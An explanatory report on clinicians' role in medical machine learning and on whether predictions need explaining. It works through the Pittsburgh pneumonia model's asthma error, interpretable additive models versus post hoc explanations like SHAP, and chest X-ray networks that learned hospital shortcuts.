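# Clinicians and machine learning: human involvement and explanation in medical AI

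## The argument for keeping clinicians involved and for explaining predictions

Machine learning programs in medicine learn from the records of past patients to predict something about a new one, such as whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer or whether a patient on the ward will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals use these programs to score risk, trigger alarms and provide extra readings of images. Many researchers hold that the programs must work in a loop with clinicians, who check, correct or overrule them. Many also hold that clinicians will not, and should not, use predictions that nobody can explain. Researchers usually present the two views as one argument, but it has several parts, and evidence for one part does not necessarily support another.

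### From patients to a probability

Most medical prediction models come from supervised learning. Developers gather past patients whose outcomes they already know. For each patient they have inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$, such as age and blood pressure, and a label $y$, which is 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 if not. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, or weights. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the formula is

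$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)}}$$

Each weight $w$ sets how strongly one input pushes the total up or down, $b$ shifts the total by the same amount for every patient, and the rest of the formula converts the total into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Training compares $p$ with $y$ for each labelled patient and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for wrong probabilities. A deep neural network learns in much the same way but has millions of weights in many layers. Developers then test the finished model on patients kept out of training. Those patients usually come from the same source as the training patients, so a good score shows only that the model is likely to work on similar patients.

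Age, pulse and blood counts are structured data, meaning they are already stored as named values. Retinal photographs, tissue slides, sound recordings and nurses' free-text notes are unstructured. A photograph, for example, is given to the model as a grid of brightness values that mean nothing individually. During training, the network builds features from these values that no person has chosen or named. This causes much of the difficulty in explaining predictions, because a doctor can interpret a weight on blood pressure but not a weight on one pixel. However, a deep network can be just as hard to interpret when all its inputs are structured.

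A probability leads to action once someone sets a threshold and the program flags every patient above it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the model flags 170 people:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. It falls as the disease gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were sick, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 8 of them along with 99 healthy people, so only about 7% of those flagged would have the condition. Accuracy alone can be very misleading,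 because a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 900 people, while the model in the table is right about 890.

Two further measures need no threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the condition occurs. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 20%, about 20 in 100 have the condition.

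### Where the human stands

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields, which used it differently. In aviation, the human was a user who had to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it was a person who authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning it was someone whose responses served as further training data. The human can also have quite different roles in medicine.

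One way to involve clinicians is to have them help train the model, mostly before it is used on real patients. They label the data, choose features and check early results. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a project in which two glaucoma specialists and two optometrists annotated data for twenty-six medical conditions. In active learning, the model selects the unlabelled cases where its predictions are least certain, an expert labels them, and training resumes.

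A clinician can also review the model's output for each decision and choose whether to use it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, reserve the term "human in the loop" for this arrangement. Their example is an alert that a patient may be deteriorating, which a clinician reviews before ordering tests or treatment.

A human can also supervise a running system, an arrangement usually called "human on the loop". The program acts first, for instance by starting a set routine of outreach to high-risk patients, and staff review selected cases afterwards or take over those the program escalates. Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish this from automated use, where people handle only escalated cases and monitor the system's safety, and from silent deployment, where the model runs on live patients but nobody treating them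 sees its output. They do not regard more automation as the natural goal. In this report, "human in the loop" covers a person who takes part in training or in each decision, and "human on the loop" refers to a supervisor.

### Holzinger's case for a doctor inside training

Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, argued that doctors should take part in training algorithms. Holzinger defined interactive machine learning as algorithms that interact with agents, who may be human, and "can optimize their learning behavior through these interactions". In ordinary supervised learning, people label the data beforehand and check the results at the end, whereas in interactive learning an expert intervenes while the algorithm is still learning and changes, for example, the distance measure it uses to group similar patients. In one procedure Holzinger described, a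 program sorts data into groups, the user asks it to split one group or merge two others, and the program makes a local edit, repeating the process until the user is satisfied. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, treat interactive machine learning as narrower than human-in-the-loop learning, which they define as also including data preparation.

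The medical reason was that clinical records are often incomplete and noisy, and there are few of them for rare diseases. Holzinger's example was CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes and, by the paper's figure, affects 5 people in 100,000. A method that needs thousands of examples has too few cases to learn from, while people can learn a pattern from a handful. Holzinger added that doctors often diagnose reliably without being able to state their rules, and hoped that interaction would pass some of this skill to the algorithm. This is slightly at odds with the demand that a model be explainable, but Holzinger also hoped that interaction would turn the "black box" into a "glass box".

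Holzinger conceded that there was "little quantitative evidence" that interactive algorithms were effective or efficient, and practically none on how the interaction improved them. Experiments were hard to repeat because nobody can copy a human expert like data or code. Holzinger also still saw learning without a human in the loop as the ultimate goal, but thought it out of reach for health care in the near future. Protein folding was one of the paper's three examples of problems that needed human help, but since 2020 the program AlphaFold has predicted protein structures without any. There is still little evidence on doctors who interact with models already in use. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* searched the literature from 2020 to July 2025 for studies of clinicians adjusting deployed models with the help of explanations, and kept 15 of 3,466 records.

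### The argument in five premises

Most of the present debate concerns the bedside, where a finished model gives a clinician a prediction. Put together from its various supporters, the argument runs:

1. Models fail in ways that their test data hide.
2. Clinicians know things about their patients that the data lack.
3. Clinician and model together can therefore do better than either alone.
4. Clinicians can combine a prediction with their own knowledge well only if they know why the model made it.
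5. Without knowing why, clinicians will not adopt the model, or cannot answer for what they do with it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described one mechanism for hidden failure. A training procedure can return many different models that score equally well on held-out patients, so developers cannot use the score to choose among them. The team trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs. The models differed only in the random starting values of the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on 287 cases from a type of camera not included in training than on the 3,712 cases in the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of the models had almost the same calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one.

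Other failures come from the data themselves. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion model that leaned on the ink with which doctors had marked lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical link to the disease. A test set with the same ink in it rewards the shortcut. (A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk is the most famous failure of a related kind.)

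More recent studies have found similar problems. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that AUCs often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on patients from elsewhere, and that more than two-thirds of the studies had not tested their model on outside patients at all. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, also from 2025, covered only six models, but all six did worse on independent data, often with the largest drop in specificity. With newer, general-purpose models, failures can be hard to see for a different reason. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four leading models of late 2025 kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy on tests of image understanding when the researchers withheld the images. Medical tests were more susceptible to this than general ones, so a high score on such a test is poor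 evidence that a model can read a scan.

The premise would no longer be convincing if silent runs at new hospitals kept reproducing the developers' test results, including the errors. Accuracy alone would not be enough evidence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 language models on written radiology questions and found that safety could not be inferred from accuracy. It recommends measuring how the remaining errors would affect patients, using the hospital's own cases.

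*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) provides an unusually clean test of whether clinicians know more than is in the data. It covers 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut, whom emergency physicians had to admit or send home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a simple points score, rates such patients' risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts such as pulse, haemoglobin and blood pressure. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have given a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 33%. The physicians' decisions had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 24%. On these figures, the score looks about as good as the physicians, arguably better.

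Alur and colleagues then paired patients whose nine values were identical. The informative pairs are those in which the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and in which only one of the two had a bad outcome (an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital after discharge). If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine values, they would have admitted the right patient about half the time. Among 1,000 pairs there were 44 informative ones, and the physicians had got 42 of them right. In symbols, the hypothesis that the data rejected is

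$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which says that once the inputs $X$ are known, the doctor's decision $\hat{Y}$ carries no further information about the outcome $Y$. An even split would have counted against the premise. The finding holds against any algorithm, however clever, that uses only those nine inputs. It does not hold against a model that also reads, say, the patient's prescriptions for blood thinners, which is the kind of extra fact the researchers suspect the physicians used. The test also assumes that the decision to admit did not itself change the outcome.

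Alur and colleagues treat extra knowledge as a necessary condition of complementarity, in which clinician and model together do better than either alone. It is not sufficient, because somebody still has to combine the two sources well. Medical informatics has a slogan for the hope that this will work, Charles Friedman's 2009 "Fundamental Theorem", which is an assertion without a proof. As Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) state it in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. That version does not compare the pair with the machine alone, so Payne and colleagues' extension adds that a health system that keeps improving the collaboration will outperform humans alone or AI alone. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*,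 consider it already established in several fields of medicine that the pair does better, though theirs is a narrative review that did not pool study results.

If a model alone outperforms a clinician working with it, the stronger version of Friedman's claim is false, but his original claim could still be true. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports such results for complex medical reasoning tasks, but cautions that these tasks cover only part of clinical practice. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a *JAMA* essay that goes further. Its writers expect human corrections to make care worse where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone.

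A doctor over-relies on a model by following its advice when it is wrong, and under-relies on it by rejecting its advice when it is right. With the model in the table above, a doctor who treats one of the 90 healthy people because it flagged them over-relies, and a doctor who dismisses one of the 80 correct flags under-relies. A doctor who agreed with the model about everybody would be wrong about 110 patients. The rate of agreement is therefore of little use by itself, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out; someone has to establish afterwards who was right. In one study they mention, AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of its disagreements with staff.

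In this argument, explanation is the remedy for both kinds of error. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care doctors to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient in whom they had not suspected it. Clinicians wanted to know which features had driven a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also wanted to see how certain the model was, which they considered a sort of explanation. The interviews show what ten people expected to find useful in a hypothetical case, but not that it would help them.

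There are two ways to give clinicians reasons for a prediction. One is to use an interpretable model, such as a points score or a short weighted sum, whose workings a person can read. The other is a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces after an opaque model has made its prediction. LIME slightly varies one patient's inputs, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to those changes. SHAP takes the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction and assigns a share of it to each of the patient's features. For images, the explanation is commonly a heatmap that colours the parts said to have influenced the prediction. *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability*, a 2026 review, warns that many post hoc explanations are approximations and may not reveal causes. The workings of an interpretable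 model show exactly how it produces a prediction, but the relationships it uses may still be mere correlations.

An experiment can also test the premise that clinicians need to know why a model made a prediction in order to use it well. One group of clinicians would get predictions with explanations, and another would get the same predictions without them. If both groups followed wrong predictions equally often and rejected right ones equally often, the explanations would not have improved their use of the predictions. The premise would be weakened even more if clinicians used a model well when they knew only its past record.

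The last premise combines a forecast with a moral claim. The forecast is that clinicians will not adopt unexplained tools, and heavy voluntary use of such a tool would refute it. If nobody used a tool that did come with explanations, that would show that explanation is not enough. Tonekaboni and colleagues' own interviews already complicate the forecast, because clinicians' continued use of a tool depended most on whether it had repeatedly been right about their own patients.

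The moral argument is about accountability for decisions. The clinicians in Toronto saw explanations largely as a way to justify themselves to patients and colleagues. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool may lead to a needless biopsy, while overruling it means extra paperwork and, if the tool was right, a delayed cancer diagnosis for which the doctor is liable. American, European and World Health Organization guidance all recommend that clinicians review such outputs, and some laws also require explanations. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reports the concern that clinicians then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that began in an opaque model.

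The claim that a doctor needs reasons in order to be answerable is about responsibility, so accuracy figures cannot refute it. An opponent might instead point out that doctors already answer for prescribing drugs on the strength of trials, even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Facts do affect whether a particular doctor can answer for a particular decision. In a commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and two co-authors say that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. An explanation can add to a doctor's knowledge of the system, but reading it takes up some of the time available for assessing outputs.

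## A pneumonia risk model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists, most of them in Pittsburgh, wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Hospital care was expensive, and patients with mild pneumonia would usually be more comfortable at home. The group planned to use a program to predict each patient's chance of dying, so that doctors could admit people at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the programs produced a rule that having asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

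*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults who were admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia and discharged in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 facts about each patient, including age, chronic illnesses, pulse, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Its main measure was the death rate among patients predicted to survive. The eight models were within 1% of each other on this measure, and when each was used to select roughly the 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died.

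One of the eight methods learned if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* how they made it less likely to label a high-risk patient low risk. When both kinds of error counted equally, the program classified 98.9% of the test patients as low risk. It was right about 90% of the time but useless for deciding whom to admit. When classifying a patient who died as low risk counted as 30 times worse than the opposite error, the program put 1,521 patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them had died. This matched the 1% death rate the clinicians wanted for that group, but overall accuracy fell to 45%.

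### Where the asthma rule came from

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described the rule twenty years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The rule reflected a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general, though the paper gives no figures for this. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk than other pneumonia patients.

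This is confounding by treatment. A feature of the patient, here asthma, influences what care the patient gets, and the care changes the outcome. The records can be used to estimate

$$P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{the care that doctors usually give such patients})$$

but a doctor who is thinking of sending somebody home needs

$$P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{care at home}).$$

The two may be close for many patients, but they are far apart for asthma patients, and a program that uses one in place of the other recommends withholding the intensive care that produced the good results. More records of the same kind would not correct the error. A test on held-out patients would not reveal it, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive care. A model with the error should score slightly better on such a test than one without it.

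Ambrosino and colleagues had recognized the general problem in 1995. Their database contained only hospital patients, and they wrote that building any model from it meant assuming that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. They planned to check this assumption on other data.

Caruana and colleagues report that the project's neural networks had the best AUCs, beating logistic regression by 0.86 to 0.77 on one dataset and by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The team still judged the networks too risky to try on patients and used logistic regression instead. Caruana and colleagues do not report finding the asthma pattern inside the networks, but they infer that it must have been there because a simpler method had found it in the same data. The team could have removed that pattern, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but it had no way of knowing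 what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The logistic regression contained the asthma error too, but someone could correct it by changing one weight.

That caution meant giving up predictive performance, at least on the dataset with the wide gap. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later study from the same line of work, still called for models with the highest possible predictive performance.

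### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as the opaque ones that a doctor could still read. They used a generalized additive model, which gives every feature its own curve and adds up the values, and extended it with terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the patient's probability of dying, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The constant $\beta_0$ is the same baseline for every patient. Each $f_j$ is a curve that gives the points for one feature, such as age, at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. Each $f_{ij}$ is a correction for two features together, which a reader can view as a coloured grid. In the pneumonia model, for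 example, cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. The training procedure fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks all 1,035 pairs of features by how much each improves the fit. It kept the best 10 pairs, which makes 56 terms including the single-feature curves.

A death rate of about 10% corresponds to a baseline of −2.20. Take a patient aged 86 with a temperature of 41.6 °C whose other terms happen to add nothing. The paper gives +0.35 for that age and at least a full point for that fever:

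$$-2.20 + 0.35 + 1.00 = -0.85, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.85}} \approx 0.30$$

So the model estimates this patient's risk of dying at 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age term is −0.27 and the estimated risk is about 19%. This sum is the whole calculation, so it leaves no part of the estimate unexplained.

Caruana and colleagues compared the model with two opaque methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many small models into one prediction. They also tried all the methods on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with almost 4,000 features and about 200,000 patients for training. These were the AUCs:

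| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable additive model performed slightly better than the opaque models on pneumonia and matched the best of them on readmission. The table does not include a neural network, but if the networks of the 1990s were about 0.02 better than logistic regression on these patients, the additive model performed roughly as well as they did. The model is harder to read on readmission, the larger task, where it has over 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, the paper shows only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk.

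### Repairing the asthma term

The additive model also contained the asthma error, and its graph for asthma shows the disease lowering the risk score. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the term or having an expert redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. The paper describes how doctors could correct the model, but does not report that any clinician did or that anyone tried the corrected model on patients, although the case is often told as one in which doctors corrected it.

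The paper shows the asthma term only as a graph, so this example assumes a value of −0.3. If the 86-year-old above has asthma, the total becomes −1.15 and the risk falls from 30% to 24%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 30%. Redrawing it as +0.3 makes the total −0.55 and the risk 37%.

These edits rest on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. Deleting the term means assuming that asthma makes no difference to the risk at home, which is probably wrong if asthma patients need the intensive care they get. Redrawing it requires choosing a number, and +0.3 is no better supported than +1, because the database has no patients who stayed at home. Making either edit also means assuming that the error is confined to one graph. But the 46 features also include wheezing and the number of chronic diseases, which counts asthma. Part of the effect of intensive care may have ended up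 in those terms, and the edit would leave it there. Retraining without the asthma feature could make this worse, because removing a feature changes the graphs of others that are correlated with it, as Caruana and colleagues note.

The readable model clearly gives experts a place to make the change. In a talk two years later, Caruana (2017) said that an expert must be able to understand and edit a model before it is used on patients, however good its test score.

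### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2019) argued more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision seriously affects people's lives, developers should build a model that people can understand instead of building an opaque one and explaining it afterwards.

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must differ from the opaque model somewhere, because a readable explanation that matched it perfectly could replace it. The user cannot tell whether the two differ for the patient at hand. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may use different features from the model. In Rudin's criminal justice example, a model might predict rearrest from age and past offences. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an "explanation" based on race could match the model's outputs well although the model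 never used race.

Rudin also argues that clinicians who want to add outside information to a risk score have to know what is already in it. A doctor can check whether the additive model includes a given blood test and how many points the test adds. With an opaque score, the doctor has to guess how much to adjust it.

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common objection, readable models are not necessarily less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. Rudin also gives a theoretical argument based on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one for a finite dataset. If this set is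 large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. D'Amour and colleagues treated such variety as a danger, but Rudin sees it as a reason to expect that a readable model exists. This is a conjecture, as Rudin acknowledges, about what is likely for a typical dataset.

Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would only require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Rudin expects resistance because companies earn money from secret models, and admits that readable ones take more work and expertise to build.

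The accuracy claim holds fairly well on hospital records, but not in every case. *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults* (2022) found that a rule-based model did about as well as opaque combinations of decision trees at predicting whether pneumonia patients would return to hospital for any reason. An opaque method called XGBoost was better at predicting returns for pneumonia itself. Rudin's rule would allow the opaque model for that second task, but it would not settle how much accuracy is worth giving up for readability, which is the choice hospitals actually face.

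Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend post hoc methods, though they too would use a simple readable model whenever possible. They argue that every technology fails sometimes, and that people can use a fallible one if they know how it fails. Researchers often misread p-values, but nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests. Explanations can also help developers discard an implausible model before it reaches a clinical trial. Their most useful point is that explanations are easier to judge for some kinds of data than for others. A doctor can judge whether it makes sense for an explanation to single out a patient's glucose level, but cannot tell from a highlighted region of a scan what the model has detected there. This is especially serious when image models rely on shortcuts.

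The asthma case offers some support to Rudin's critics. The Pittsburgh team could have found the error in a neural network by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. This test doesn't require a readable model, but someone has to think of checking asthma, then pregnancy, and everything else on the list. Post hoc methods automate this kind of probing.

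### SHAP values and what clinicians prefer

The best-known such method for structured data is SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to set each feature's share of the gap between a patient's prediction and the average. Suppose the average risk is 10% and the model predicts 30% for an 86-year-old with a fever. To estimate what the model would predict from age alone, SHAP fills in the other features with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. Say this gives 14% for age alone and 22% for fever alone. Age adds 4 points if it comes first (10 to 14) and 8 if it comes after fever (22 to 30), so its SHAP value is the average, 6. Fever adds 12 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after age, so its value is 14. The two values add up to the 20-point gap. With more features, SHAP averages over all possible orders, or approximates that average.

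Because the shares always add up, the complaint that explanations fail to match the model applies only partly to SHAP. But the filled-in patients may be combinations that never occur in reality, and Cinà and colleagues note that this leaves the method open to deliberate manipulation. The shares also don't describe how the model computes. Applied to an opaque model with the asthma error, SHAP would probably show asthma pulling the risk down. That would be accurate about the model and might alert a doctor, but the model would still have no term to delete.

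In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten doctors in Pavia to look at patients with COVID-19 and predictions of whether each needed hospital care or could go home, much the same decision as in Pittsburgh. For every patient, the doctors saw three explanations: SHAP values, a small decision tree fitted around the patient, and a Bayesian network, a readable model that draws the links between features as a diagram. SHAP was the favourite in 72% of answers from infectious-disease specialists and 44% of those from emergency doctors, who often preferred the tree. The Bayesian network, the kind of readable model Rudin prefers, got the lowest ratings for clarity and usefulness, although the researchers suspect that their training session had not explained it well enough.

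The doctors also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had picked the cases so that exactly half the predictions were wrong. This looks like heavy over-reliance, but the study can't show that the explanations caused it, because there was no group without explanations, and the wrong predictions all came at the end and may have concerned harder patients. Randomized experiments on catching errors are better evidence of whether explanations cause over-reliance. In one on prescribing, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors who saw a list of important features with the AI's suggestion did not follow it significantly more than when they saw the suggestion alone.

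Other studies suggest that preference depends a good deal on presentation and familiarity. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that members of the public and medical students preferred a rival method to SHAP, largely because they liked text better than charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP, and many said it matched their experience, though one participant admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. The evidence is also thin. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) collected 31 user studies, which typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians. More than 80% tested post hoc methods, so there is little evidence on how well readable methods work for clinicians.

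### What the reader has to know already

The feeling that an explanation matches experience is a weak check. The asthma result stood out because it contradicted what doctors know, and because someone on the team also knew how hospitals treat asthma patients. The graph didn't provide that knowledge. It shows only an association, and would look the same if asthma really did protect people.

The other graphs in the additive model are harder to judge. The model also assigns lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but leave this to further investigation. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, although it had readable models too. Risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that the second might arise because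 doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or might be an accident of the data. The heart rate graph has no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the database records both normal and missing values as zero. The readable model exposed this flaw in the records, which nobody had been looking for and a test score could not have revealed.

Errors that agree with medical expectation would be the hardest to find. In the model, cancer greatly raises the risk of death, as doctors would expect. If doctors treated pneumonia less aggressively in people with terminal cancer, part of that increase would come from the treatment, just as treatment lowered the risk for asthma patients, but readers would be unlikely to question the graph.

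The case therefore supports reviewing a whole model before anyone uses it, but it doesn't show that clinicians need a reason for every prediction. The people who caught the asthma rule did so in that kind of review. They had time to argue about the rule, and one of them had to know the relevant medicine. A doctor in an emergency department who sees "asthma: −0.3" beside one patient's score has the same clue but only a few seconds to act on it.

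Better data would help more than either kind of reader. Ambrosino and colleagues intended to evaluate their rules on data from a second study that included outpatients. But even those data could show the true risk for asthma patients at home only if doctors had sent some of them home, and randomly assigning patients to home or hospital care to measure that risk would usually be unethical.

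## Chest X-ray models that relied on the wrong features

The Pittsburgh team could catch the asthma error because asthma was a named input. An X-ray has no named inputs, and some of the patterns a neural network learns from it are unrelated to the lungs.

### How a network gets from pixels to a probability

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shrank each chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 50,176 brightness values. They fed these to DenseNet-121, a standard network with 121 layers, most of them convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products. Here is a simple filter:

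$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum is 0 over an evenly bright patch. Over a patch with a brightness of 20 in the left column and 200 in the right, it is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges, such as the side of the heart. Filters are learned during training, not written by hand. Zech and colleagues started with weights from a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted them by training on X-rays.

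The results form a new grid, a feature map, which records where in the image the pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps and so responds to combinations of patterns. The network also shrinks the maps as it goes, and ends with 1,024 of them, each 7 by 7 cells. It averages each map into one number and feeds the 1,024 averages into the logistic regression formula, in place of age and blood pressure. (Zech and colleagues put one more small layer before this step.)

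The network's last step is as simple as a risk score, but its inputs have no medical names. One feature may respond to hazy lung tissue, to the edge of a metal marker, or to both. Interpreting the pixels instead doesn't help, because the same pixel position can show the lung in one patient and the shoulder in another who stood differently. None of the network's 6,963,081 adjustable numbers was an asthma term that a doctor could delete.

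### Pneumonia models that could recognize the hospital

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Text-reading programs had labelled most of the images from radiologists' reports. By these labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained one model on each of the two larger collections and one on both, and tested them on patients kept out of training. These were the AUCs:

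| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 is odd. The same model scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that test.

For example, suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 100 patients to a test, and 40 patients at A and 10 at B have pneumonia. A program ignores the lungs and gives everyone at A a 40% probability of pneumonia and everyone at B 10%. We find its AUC by comparing every sick patient with every healthy one, counting ties as half. Of the 50 sick patients, 80% are at A, and of the 150 healthy ones, 60% are at B.

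| Pair of patients | Share of all pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sick at A, healthy at B | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | Right |
| Both at the same hospital | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% | Tie |
| Sick at B, healthy at A | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | Wrong |

The AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, although the program is useless to a doctor at either hospital. A network that does use the lungs might rank 75% of pairs correctly, whichever hospital the patients come from. If it also learns to rank every patient at A above every patient at B, its AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.48 + 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.81, but it gets no better at finding pneumonia within either hospital.

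The hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study differed far more than A and B. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set, higher than any of their networks achieved on patients from a single source.

To check whether the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, the team built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the rise at the same hospitals is hard to explain unless the networks used the shortcut. Pooling the real data did not clearly make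 the model worse, since 0.815 is the best result in the Indiana column, but it did make the test score a poor guide to how the model would do elsewhere.

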